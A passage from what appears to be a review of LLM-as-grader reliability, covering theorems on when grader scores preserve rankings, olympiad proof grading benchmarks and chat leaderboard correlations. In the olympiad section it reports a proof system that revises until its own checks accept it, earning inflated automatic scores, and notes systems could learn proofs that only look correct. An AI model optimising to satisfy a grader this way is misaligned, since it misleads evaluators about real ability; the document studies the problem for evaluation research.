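The correction requires true grades for a sample of answers, which are used to estimate t and f. If the rates are the same for all examinees, it restores the true gaps without changing the order. Fiedler estimated the rates from Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, which increased Gemma 3's false deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points with one grader and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other. This happened because dividing by t − f enlarges a gap regardless of which model is ahead.

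A grader's errors can also cancel by luck. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Gemma 3's actual lead over Qwen was 2.6 points, and Mistral Large's grading gave it a lead of 2.5. But t − f was only 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.18 for Qwen. If t and f had been the same for both models, with t − f that low, the measured lead would have shrunk to about half a point.

Newer graders make far fewer errors when they have a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) had an agreement with the program, measured by Scott's pi, of 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it only had to compare them with the reference. Qwen3, with just 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97 with the reference. On science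 and general-knowledge questions, recent models with a reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. When t is close to 1 and f is close to 0 for everyone, the rates can differ only slightly between examinees.

### Two grade levels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when an LLM grader's scores reveal the true order of examinees without human grades. They assume an unlimited number of questions, so chance plays no part. Their main condition, constancy, is that the probability of the grader giving a particular grade depends only on the answer's true grade, not on who wrote the answer.

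Their first theorem is that, for right-or-wrong grading, one grader reveals the true order if it satisfies constancy and does better than chance, meaning only that t is larger than f. The grader can be very inaccurate, and nobody needs to know its error rates.

The proof can be pictured by placing each examinee on a line according to the share of its answers that the grader accepts. An examinee that was always wrong would be at f, and one that was always right would be at t. All others lie in between, closer to t the more accurate they are. So as long as t is to the right of f, an examinee further to the right is more accurate, even if the positions of f and t are unknown.

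The theorem also covers graders that treat their own answers differently from everyone else's, but it then requires at least two graders and four examinees. Each grader's score for itself is discarded, and the two graders' scales are compared using two examinees that are not graders. Suppose grader A gives those two 50% and 70%, and gives grader B 60%, halfway between them. Grader B gives the same two 60% and 90%, and gives grader A 80%, two thirds of the way from the lower score to the higher. Two thirds is further up the scale than halfway, so A is more accurate than B.

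If the grader's leniency varies between examinees, the order is guaranteed for every possible pair of accuracies only if the grader is at least as lenient to the stronger examinee as to the weaker one, on both correct and wrong answers. The example with f = 0.34 breaks this condition, though breaking it doesn't always swap the order.

### Three or more grade levels

The second theorem is that constancy is not enough to determine the true order when there are three or more grades. Even with unlimited questions, the same LLM grades can fit opposite true orders.

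Suppose answers earn 0, 1 or 2 points. An LLM grader gives examinee X 0 points on 40% of its answers, 1 point on 20% and 2 points on 40%. It gives examinee Y 0 points on 30%, 1 point on 50% and 2 points on 20%. The table shows two graders that could have produced these grades. One is always right, and the other gives 0 points to a third of the answers that deserve 1 but is otherwise right. Each grader treats X and Y alike.

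| If the grader is | X's true shares of 0, 1 and 2 points | X's true average | Y's true shares of 0, 1 and 2 points | Y's true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40%, 20%, 40% | 1.00 | 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.90 |
| Harsh on 1-point answers | 30%, 30%, 40% | 1.10 | 5%, 75%, 20% | 1.15 |

X is better in the first case and Y in the second. Y gains more from the correction because it has more 1-point answers. We can't tell from the LLM's grades which case is true, and asking more questions would only give us the same percentages with more certainty.

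Vossler and colleagues explain this with a triangle instead of the line. Its corners represent examinees that receive only 0s, only 1s or only 2s from the LLM grader, and every other mixture of grades is a point inside. Three more points show the grades the LLM would give to hypothetical examinees whose answers all deserve 0, all deserve 1 or all deserve 2. If the LLM makes mistakes, these points form a smaller triangle. Every real examinee lies within the smaller triangle, and its true mixture of grades depends on how close it is to each of that triangle's corners.

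The positions of those corners are unknown. Moving the ends of the line can't change which examinee is further to the right, but moving one corner of the triangle can change the examinees' true averages by different amounts and so reverse their order. In the example, the harsh grader moves the corner for 1-point answers a third of the way towards the corner for 0-point answers.

Adding more LLM graders doesn't remove the problem, because their corners are unknown too. Human grades on a sample of answers would help, since they show how the grader treats each kind of answer. Even under the theorem, some pairs are not in doubt. If one examinee gets mostly 2s and another mostly 0s, no plausible grader would reverse their order.

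### Which benchmark rankings were robust

Vossler and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by estimating rankings on five benchmarks, first assuming constancy and then allowing larger and larger departures from it. For most of the benchmarks, the graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models chosen because they were imperfect, and they graded without reference answers.

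As a measure of stability, the table gives the correlation between the rankings under constancy and under the largest departure from it. The last column gives Spearman's rho between the graders' simple average scores and the reference ranking.

| Benchmark | Task | Stability | Rho with the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, right or wrong | Above 0.95 | 0.92 |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge, right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.88 |
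| SummEval | Summaries, five grades | Above 0.95 | 0.89 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations, five grades | Above 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level mathematics, three grades | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The number of grades does not predict which rankings are stable. The SummEval and MT-Bench rankings use five grades and were stable, while the MMLU-Pro ranking uses only two and was the least stable. This is compatible with the first theorem, which protects a two-grade ranking only if constancy holds. An unstable ranking is not necessarily wrong, since the MMLU-Pro ranking was about as close to its reference as the SummEval ranking was to its own.

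The spacing of the examinees explains more. On MT-Bench the chatbots fell into clear tiers, so moving the corners of the triangle hardly affected their order. On Omni-MATH many examinees had similar mixtures of grades and lay close together near the middle, so small changes in the assumed error rates could reorder them. Omni-MATH's reference ranking is also weaker evidence than the other four, which came from answer keys or human ratings. It came from the same two LLM graders, this time with access to reference solutions.

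## Olympiad proofs: averages that agree and single grades that do not

A grader has to check a proof line by line, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested LLM graders on proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Their grader's average scores correlated with the experts', with a Pearson's r of up to 0.96. In a separate test on single proofs, the best LLM chose the correct category out of four only 54% of the time.

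### Two tests of proof grading

The averages come from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems, half basic and half advanced. Experts gave each AI-written proof a whole-number mark from 0 to 7, as at the real Olympiad. The LLM grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its prompt included a reference solution and guidelines on which steps earn credit. The grader could give only 7 (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0 (incorrect).

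The examinees were 14 public AI systems. The two sets of averages correlated at r = 0.96 on the basic problems and r = 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, which the team had built while preparing for the 2025 Olympiad, the correlation on the advanced problems was r = 0.87.

The 54% comes from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 proofs of the advanced problems with expert grades. It has roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect proofs, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Five models sorted the proofs into these four categories, seeing only the problem and the proof. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%.

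Luong and colleagues explain the contrast in two ways. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on individual proofs, and the grader in the first test had reference solutions and guidelines that the models in the second test lacked. The two tests also used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. With reference solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right category for 59.4% of the 1,000 proofs, up from 44.3%, and its mean absolute error fell from 2.1 marks to 1.2. Even with this help, it put about two in five proofs into the wrong category.

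Many of those errors are small. When Dang and colleagues merged the "incorrect" and "partial" categories, the share of correct choices rose to 73.5%. Experts give partial progress 1 to 3 marks out of seven, so confusing these two categories changes an examinee's grade by at most three marks. *RefGrader* describes a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flagged wrong solutions reliably but was poor at deciding how much partial credit they deserved.

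### What averaging removes

Severity cancels in a ranking, so it can be left out here. The rest of the grader's error on examinee i's proof of problem k has two parts:

e(i,k) = b(i) + u(i,k)

Here b(i) is the examinee-specific bias, and u(i,k) is a random error that averages zero over many proofs and has standard deviation σ. Over K problems, the error in the examinee's average is

b(i) + [u(i,1) + … + u(i,K)] / K

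If the random errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. The random part of the error therefore has a standard deviation of σ/√K. Quadrupling the number of problems halves this standard deviation but does not change b(i).

Suppose σ is 2 marks. A grader would have an error of this size if it were exactly right on eleven proofs out of twelve and off by all seven marks on the twelfth, too high as often as too low. Over 30 problems, the standard deviation for one examinee's average is

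2 / √30 = 0.37 marks, or 5.2% of the 7 available

It is √2 times as large for the difference between two examinees, at 0.52 marks or 7.4 percentage points. Two marks is a plausible root-mean-square error, because a mean absolute error of 1.2 marks implies a root-mean-square error between 1.2 and 2.9 if no error exceeds seven marks.

The next table shows how often random error of this size would swap the ranks of two examinees, assuming the errors in their averages follow a bell curve.

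| Gap between the experts' averages (percentage points) | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

Bias is harder to predict, but one of the grader's failures shows how it could arise. An AI system solved a geometry problem using a method that was in neither the reference solution nor the guidelines. One lemma lacked a condition that was easy to supply, so the expert gave the proof 6 marks out of 7. The LLM grader marked the whole solution as wrong. An examinee that often finds unconventional proofs would repeatedly lose marks this way.

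A much larger bias appears when a system revises its work to satisfy a grader. One of the 14 examinees was Huang and Yang's procedure, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a proof, then criticizes and revises it until its own checks accept it five times in a row. According to Dang and colleagues, the procedure produced accepted proofs for 28 of the 30 advanced problems, which would score 93% if they were all correct. The experts gave it 24.8%. Because the procedure keeps revising until its own checks pass, nearly all the remaining grading errors are in its favour.

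The benchmark's own grader also had a large error on Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold), the system that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The grader's score differed from the experts' by 15 percentage points, about three times the random error in the example. The difference is therefore probably systematic, though some of it may be leniency that also raised other examinees' scores. Deep Think was 28 points ahead of the runner-up, so this error alone could not have moved it out of first place.

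### Close scores in the experts' own table

On the advanced problems, o3 scored 20.5% and GPT-5 scored 20.0%, or 43 and 42 marks out of 210 (30 problems worth seven marks each). The one-mark lead means little, as the breakdown by source shows, converted here from percentages to marks.

| Source of the problems | Marks available | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written | 126 | 19 | 20 |
| Adapted from the 2024 IMO | 42 | 2 | 14 |
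| 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad | 42 | 22 | 8 |
| All advanced problems | 210 | 43 | 42 |

Without the six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5 would lead o3 on the advanced problems by 34 marks to 21. It also leads on the basic set, with 59.0% to o3's 54.8%. An LLM grader that put GPT-5 ahead on the advanced problems could therefore hardly be called wrong. With a random error of 2 marks per proof, it would take 7,200 problems to reduce the standard deviation of the difference in average marks to the size of o3's lead on the advanced set.

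The scores would also change if the systems tried again, since an AI system can produce a good proof on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Dang and colleagues ran the cheapest version of their proof-writing system ten times on the advanced problems. The automatic grader's marks gave a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 49.1% to 56.1%, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between single runs. Some of that variation comes from the grader, but the experts marked only one proof per problem from each system, so two systems with close scores could swap places on a second attempt.

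Technical faults also affect the ranking. Grok 4 (heavy) scored 23.3%, but three of its 30 problems counted as zero because the queries failed. Those problems were worth 10 percentage points, and the next six systems on the official leaderboard all trailed it by less than that.

That leaderboard listed 19 systems in late November 2025, all with expert grades. Luong and colleagues reported scores between 17.6% and 24.8% for eight of them, including three tied at 18.6%. These eight scores span 7.2 points, slightly less than the standard deviation of a single difference in the worked example.

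The leading systems have since become much stronger. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in February that experts gave a newer Deep Think about 90% and Aletheia, the company's mathematics research system, slightly more. According to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, GPT-5.5 Pro was second in June with 88.1% and GPT-5.5 was fourth with 71.9%. The best version of Dang and colleagues' system scored 87.6% under the automatic grader.

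As a result, close scores are now a problem at the top of the table as well as in the middle. The difference between 90% and 88.1% is four marks out of 210. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI system to earn a perfect score at the Olympiad itself, in July 2026. If several systems solve every problem, even a perfect grader will give them equal scores.

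### How one distant leader holds up Pearson's r

The correlation of 0.93 was calculated across 14 systems. Deep Think (IMO Gold) scored 65.7%, the runner-up scored 37.6%, and the other twelve scored less than 25%. Pearson's r depends on squared distances from the mean, and Deep Think alone accounts for 61% of the total squared distance in the experts' scores. A grader that recognizes one outstanding system therefore gets a high r almost regardless of how it scores the rest.

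The next table shows three hypothetical graders. Each gives the same 14 scores as the experts, but the last two give some of them to the wrong systems.

| Hypothetical grader | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the experts exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverses the order of the five systems between 17.6% and 24.8% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Reverses the order of all twelve systems below 25% | 0.64 | −0.45 |

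Reversing the order of the middle group misorders all ten of its pairs but lowers r by little more than 0.01. Reversing the order of the bottom twelve misorders most of the 91 pairs, yet r is still clearly positive.

Luong and colleagues plotted the real grader's averages without tabulating them, so r can't be recalculated exactly without Deep Think. A rough estimate is possible if the grader's errors are about equally large for every system and unrelated to the system's true score. Then

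r = √(V / (V + E))

where V is the variance of the experts' averages and E is the variance of the errors. V is 295 for the 14 systems, so an r of 0.93 implies that E is about 46, an error of nearly 7 percentage points per system. Without Deep Think, V falls to 110 and r to about 0.84. Without the runner-up as well, r is about 0.76.

These figures mean that 0.93 mostly describes how well the grader separates strong systems from weak ones. They don't mean that the grader is worse than it seemed, since its errors are the same size throughout. An error of 7 points hardly affects Deep Think's position, but it is as large as the spread of the whole middle group. The correlation of 0.87 across 170 internal systems is lower but more informative, because it probably depends less on a single examinee.

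### Later checks against experts

Dang and colleagues had experts grade one full run of each of two versions of their system, without knowing the automatic grades. The expert and automatic scores were highly consistent. This is useful evidence that the automatic scores are at about the right level, particularly because the system contains its own LLM grader and could have learned to produce proofs that only look correct. But it is weak evidence that automatic graders rank examinees as experts do, because the two versions give only one pair to compare.

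Researchers also have to choose which LLM to use as a grader, and the ranking of graders can change from one dataset to another. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared three inexpensive models with downloadable weights. Each model saw a reference solution and decided whether a proof deserved a pass, meaning at least 6 marks. Grayzel tested the models on IMO-GradingBench and then on ProofBench, a collection of 435 AI-written proofs with expert grades. The table gives each model's Cohen's kappa with the experts' pass decisions.

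| LLM grader | IMO-GradingBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.717 | 0.609 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.668 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.604 | 0.730 |

The order reversed completely. With only three graders, a random ordering would be an exact reversal one time in six, so this doesn't prove that ProofBench favours Gemma. But it shows the risk of choosing a grader because it came first on one dataset. DeepSeek, the strictest of the three, passed 81% of the proofs that experts had passed on IMO-GradingBench but only 61% on ProofBench. Results also vary by chance between runs. In four runs on the same 200 proofs, GPT-OSS agreed with the experts' pass decisions between 82.9% and 87.5% of the time.

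DeepSeek's strictness was fairly even across the three AI systems that had written the ProofBench proofs. Compared with the experts, it lowered the pass rate by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. Most of this strictness would cancel out in a ranking. The remaining 4.1-point advantage for DeepSeek-R1 over o3 might be self-preference, but Grayzel cautions that the sample is too small to tell.

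Some of the disagreement with experts may not come from grading errors by the models. Grayzel examined a rule that passed a proof only if all three models did, and had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regrade 40 proofs on which the rule and the experts disagreed. Without seeing the earlier grades, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 22 and with the rule on 18. Its decisions often depended on a technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. The grading scale also explains some of the disagreement. Of the 45 proofs in the full collection that the rule passed and the experts failed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5, which the models could not give.

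Disagreement among experts limits how closely any grader can be expected to match one of them. Luong and colleagues describe olympiad grades as usually quite consistent, since most solutions earn either 5 to 7 marks or 0 to 2 and detailed schemes set out what earns credit. Research mathematics is probably harder to grade consistently because solutions are less predictable. Experts are still the reference for grading it. In *IMProofBench* (2025), each research-level problem's author grades the main solution from 0 to 3. First Proof (2026), a test of AI systems on ten research problems, brought together thirty experts in October 2026 to grade anonymized solutions.

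### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write several answers to the same question and use an LLM grader to pick one. The choice depends on the grades of individual answers, so a high correlation between the grader's averages and the experts' averages is no evidence that the grader can choose well. Even a correlation computed over individual answers can mislead.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with chat answers instead of proofs. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Over all the answers, its scores had a moderate r of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the grader achieved:

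recovery = (grader's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. Recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

The correlation made the grader look much more useful than it was, because 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Some prompts led to four good answers and others to four poor ones. Detecting these differences raises r but doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, r was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

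Tied scores explain some of the failure. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers side by side and asked which was better, recovery on 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. The grader could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not show. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing models across many prompts.

LLM graders can choose well among proofs if they have enough help. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) provided a strong model with reference solutions and marking schemes, and combined several of its gradings. When it chose from 16 proofs of each problem, experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 marks out of 7. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62, and those of a grader that only judged proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48, so the model closed 78% of the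 gap between them. This percentage can't be compared directly with Landesberg's, which use a random choice as the baseline. The result also doesn't apply to unsolved problems, which have no reference solution to give the grader.

A grader's accuracy on single proofs does not reliably predict its usefulness either. Dang and colleagues' system alternates between writing proofs and grading them, and stops early if the grader gives a proof full marks three times. They tried a very strict grader and a milder version that was also given three earlier attempts at the problem. On IMO-GradingBench, the strict grader put only 28.1% of proofs in the right category and the milder one 49.8%, but the system worked better with the strict grader.

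Wrongly accepting a proof can end the search with a bad answer, while wrongly rejecting one only leads to another attempt. Of the proofs that experts had marked at 5 or below, the strict grader gave 6 or 7 marks to 17.2% and the milder one to 26.9%. The benchmark's own grader did so for 31.7%, even with reference solutions. If one of four proofs is correct and this grader's errors are independent, it will give 6 or 7 marks to at least one of the three flawed proofs about 68% of the time.

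## Chat leaderboards: agreement overall and among close systems

An automatic leaderboard ranks chatbots by having an LLM grade their answers to open-ended requests, such as drafting an email or fixing a piece of code. Developers use these leaderboards because they are cheap and their rankings closely match the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. The match is poor among systems with similar scores. On AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, Kendall's tau with the Arena ranking is 0.87 over all pairs of systems but only 0.20 over pairs less than two points apart. This drop is a good reason to distrust small differences in score, but it is weak evidence that the grader is biased, because most of it would occur with any imperfect grader.

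### How the leaderboards score a system

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions. The tested system and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all of them. A grader, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and outputs the probability that the tested system's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the system's win rate, so the baseline would score 50%.

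The original grader favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. They corrected for this with a regression that splits each result into three parts:

P(win) = logistic(M + L + D)

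M is the system's advantage over the baseline, L depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and D reflects how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Setting L to zero and recalculating the average estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same changes of prompt. Spearman's rho with the Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 systems, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

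Arena-Hard works in much the same way. Its first version has 500 difficult prompts. The grader compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and picks one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse".

Both leaderboards use Chatbot Arena as their reference ranking, so "agreement with humans" here means agreement with crowd votes, not expert grades. An Arena visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed systems and votes for one. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into ratings. If system A's rating is d points higher than system B's, the model expects A to win a share of

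1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. A lead of 40 points corresponds to winning 56% of the time, and a lead of 100 points to 64%. Dubois and colleagues call the votes a "silver standard", because visitors may respond to an answer's style more than to its accuracy.

### Agreement among close systems

Developers usually need a leaderboard to tell whether a new training method has made a model slightly better, and rarely to tell an excellent chatbot from a poor one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) note in *The Progress Illusion* that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, report only AlpacaEval results. The gains in such papers are typically about two points.

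Xu and colleagues therefore recomputed tau using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differ by less than a chosen margin. The table shows the results for a margin the size of a typical reported gain.

| Leaderboard | Tau over all pairs | Margin (points) | Tau over pairs within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 |
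| MT-bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 |

The margin for MT-bench is smaller because its scores run only from 1 to 10. MixEval-Hard reuses questions with known answers from existing benchmarks.

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.869 means AlpacaEval and the voters put 93% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.196 means they do so for 60%. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement improves as the margin grows. AlpacaEval's tau rises to 0.517 for pairs within 5 points and 0.730 for pairs within 10. The results become erratic at very small margins. MixEval-Hard has a tau of exactly −1 for pairs within 0.3 points, which probably means there were only a few such pairs.

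The method comes from *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), which studied ROUGE, a metric that scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. A survey of recent papers found that they reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE points. On one dataset of 16 systems, tau with human ratings was 0.45 over all pairs and about 0.08 over pairs within 0.5 points. On another, with 25 systems, it fell from 0.73 to zero. The first dataset had only about 24 pairs that close, so a tau of 0.08 amounts to 13 pairs in the same order and 11 in the opposite order.

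### Why a widely spread field raises tau

A set of systems that ranges from very weak to very strong contains many pairs that almost any grader orders correctly. Each of these easy pairs counts as much towards tau as a difficult one.

Suppose an LLM grader scores five systems with errors of −2, +1, −1, +2 and 0 points. The table shows the effect of these errors on five systems spaced 10 points apart and on five spaced 1 point apart.

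| System | Error | Wide field: reference score | Wide field: LLM score | Narrow field: reference score | Narrow field: LLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 80 | 78 | 62 | 60 |
| B | +1 | 70 | 71 | 61 | 62 |
| C | −1 | 60 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| D | +2 | 50 | 52 | 59 | 61 |
| E | 0 | 40 | 40 | 58 | 58 |

In the wide field every pair keeps its order, so tau is 1. In the narrow field B overtakes A, and D overtakes both A and C. This swaps three of the ten pairs and lowers tau to 0.4, although the grader is equally accurate in both fields.

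If five much weaker systems, scoring 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5, are added to the narrow field with the same errors, there are 45 pairs but still only three swaps. Tau rises to 39/45, or 0.87, even though the grader is no better at ordering the original five.

The same thing happens on a real leaderboard. Xu and colleagues list Arena ratings and WildBench scores for 21 systems, with the WildBench scores based on 1,024 prompts. Two of the 210 pairs of systems have tied Arena ratings, and WildBench ranks ten of the other 208 in the opposite order from Arena. The next table sorts those 208 pairs by how close the systems are.

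| Pairs | Number | Swapped | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 208 | 10 | 0.90 |
| WildBench scores less than 2 points apart | 11 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Arena ratings up to 40 points apart | 46 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Arena ratings more than 40 points apart | 162 | 0 | 1.00 |

All ten swaps involve systems within 34 rating points of each other, so the voters' favourite has an expected win rate of at most 55%. For example, Llama 3 70B is half a point ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on WildBench but 21 points behind it in the Arena. The tau of 0.45 comes from only eleven pairs, and one more swap would lower it to 0.27.

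The middle two rows are useful for different questions. A developer whose model has just scored 1.5 points above a rival wants to know whether people would also prefer it, so the relevant pairs are those with close automatic scores. To test whether a grader can detect small differences that people perceive, one should choose the pairs by their human ratings instead.

### How much of the drop to expect from any grader

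Some drop is unavoidable when pairs have close automatic scores, because small errors can swap their order. The question is whether AlpacaEval's drop is larger than we would expect from its overall accuracy.

A rough calculation suggests that it isn't. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, tau and Pearson's r are related by

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

so a tau of 0.869 implies an r of 0.979. For two systems whose win rates are d points apart, the chance that the voters put them in the same order is then

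Φ( r × d / (S × √(2(1 − r²))) )

S is the standard deviation of win rates across all systems, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. Pairs within 2 points of each other are about 1 point apart on average. If S is 12 points, the chance of agreement on such a pair is about 61%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.22. The expected tau is about 0.26 if S is 10 points and 0.18 if S is 15. Xu and colleagues found 0.196. Errors of the same size across all systems would therefore explain the drop, so there is no need to assume that the grader is worse at judging close systems.

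This doesn't show where the errors come from. They could come from biases for or against particular systems, noise in the votes, or differences between the prompts the voters and the grader saw. The limited number of instructions also contributes. With 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.6 points for a 30% win rate and about 2.3 points for the difference between two such rates, if they are independent. The systems answer the same instructions, which probably reduces the error of the difference somewhat, but a two-point lead could easily disappear with a new set.

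The human order is uncertain among close systems too. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 documents with human ratings, tau between the resulting human rankings averaged only about 0.80 to 0.85. They caution that there may be too few human ratings to tell close systems apart, in which case nobody can know how well a metric orders them.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, dealt with this problem by keeping only pairs of systems whose 95% confidence intervals in the Arena ratings don't overlap. They ranked 18 systems with 12 LLM graders and used the human ratings to identify close pairs. Agreement still fell sharply on these close pairs for almost all graders. With GPT-4o grading answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, tau was about 0.25 lower for pairs within roughly 40 rating points than for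 all the pairs they kept.

Noise in the votes is therefore not the whole explanation. But this result doesn't prove bias, since a grader with purely random errors would also swap close pairs more often than distant ones. The sample of close pairs is also small. Eighteen systems form 153 pairs, so the closest 5% are at most eight pairs, and a single swap among eight changes tau by 0.25.

Xu and colleagues conclude that improvements of the usual size on these leaderboards are not meaningful. That is a fair warning about any single result, but Deutsch and colleagues point out that if a metric is right slightly more often than it is wrong, many small reported gains will still add up to real progress, even though some of the gains are false.

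It is also unclear how well the results apply to developers' own comparisons, which are often between two versions of the same model. Close pairs on a leaderboard may come from different companies and have little else in common. A grader may make similar errors on two versions of a model, and these would cancel out, making its ordering more reliable than these values of tau suggest. But training can also change the features that mislead a grader, such as length. Before the length correction, asking the baseline model for more detail raised its score by 14 points. Settling this would take human votes on pairs of related models.

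### Differences among graders

In *JuStRank*, the test of 63 systems on 500 prompts, Gera and colleagues compared 48 grader set-ups. Eight were reward models, which output a quality score instead of text. The other forty were ten LLMs with four prompts each:

- a score from 0 to 100
- one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
- a yes-or-no question about whether the response is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
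- a comparison with a fixed model's answer

Qwen2.5 72B with the five labels had the highest tau, 0.83. Of the 63 systems, 59 had Arena ratings, which gives 1,711 pairs. Even this grader ranked about 150 of them in the opposite order from the voters. As with the other leaderboards, this tau covers easy and difficult pairs together.

The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. Under one way of combining the scores, Mistral Large had a tau of 0.81 when it was asked for a label and 0.37 when it was asked the yes-or-no question. Asking for a score or a label generally worked better than asking for a comparison, although GPT-4o did best with comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found large differences between prompts. On AlpacaEval's instructions, GPT-4o had a tau of 0.75 when it chose the better answer and 0.50 when it chose among five verdicts, the format Arena-Hard uses.

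Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests how often a grader picks the better of two responses, and found that higher accuracy there didn't always go with better rankings. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed slightly and the developers of some reward models may have tuned them to RewardBench. Gao and colleagues ran a cleaner test on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences for individual answers. They ordered the graders by accuracy on single comparisons and again by how well they ranked the systems, using the same answers and human preferences both times. The two orders still differed considerably.

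#### Decisiveness

Many graders exaggerate the difference between strong and weak systems. Where voters prefer one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tends to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness. They measure it by fitting a curve that converts the voters' win rate p into the grader's, with a single parameter, α. When α is 1 the two win rates are equal. When α is 2 the grader's win rate is

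3p² − 2p³

so 80% becomes 90%. The 48 set-ups ranged from about 0.6 to 5.5.

The curve always rises and passes through 50%, so decisiveness alone never changes which of two systems wins more often. It can help, because a wider gap takes fewer answers to detect. More decisive graders tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of 0.55 between α and tau. But users can't treat the grader's win rate as an estimate of how often people would prefer a system.

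The cause is uncertain. The graders may only look overconfident in comparison with voters, whose different tastes pull their combined win rates towards 50%. Or the graders may rely on superficial signs that an answer comes from a strong system. The large variation among graders suggests the second explanation, but Gera and colleagues don't consider the question settled.

#### Bias towards particular systems

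After adjusting for decisiveness, Gera and colleagues looked for systems that graders treated better or worse than voters did. Most graders strongly favoured Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They tended to underrate GPT-4-0613, which voters ranked 27th but graders gave a median rank of 38th.

Averaging several graders would not remove errors they share. Such errors are stronger evidence of bias than a low tau among close pairs, because they run in the same direction across many graders. Some of Athene's advantage could still come from the difference in prompts. Researchers can rule this out only by having LLMs grade the same answers that people voted on.

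### The choice of comparison model

Comparing every pair of 22 systems on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons, whereas comparing each system with one fixed model takes at most 16,500. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use the second method.

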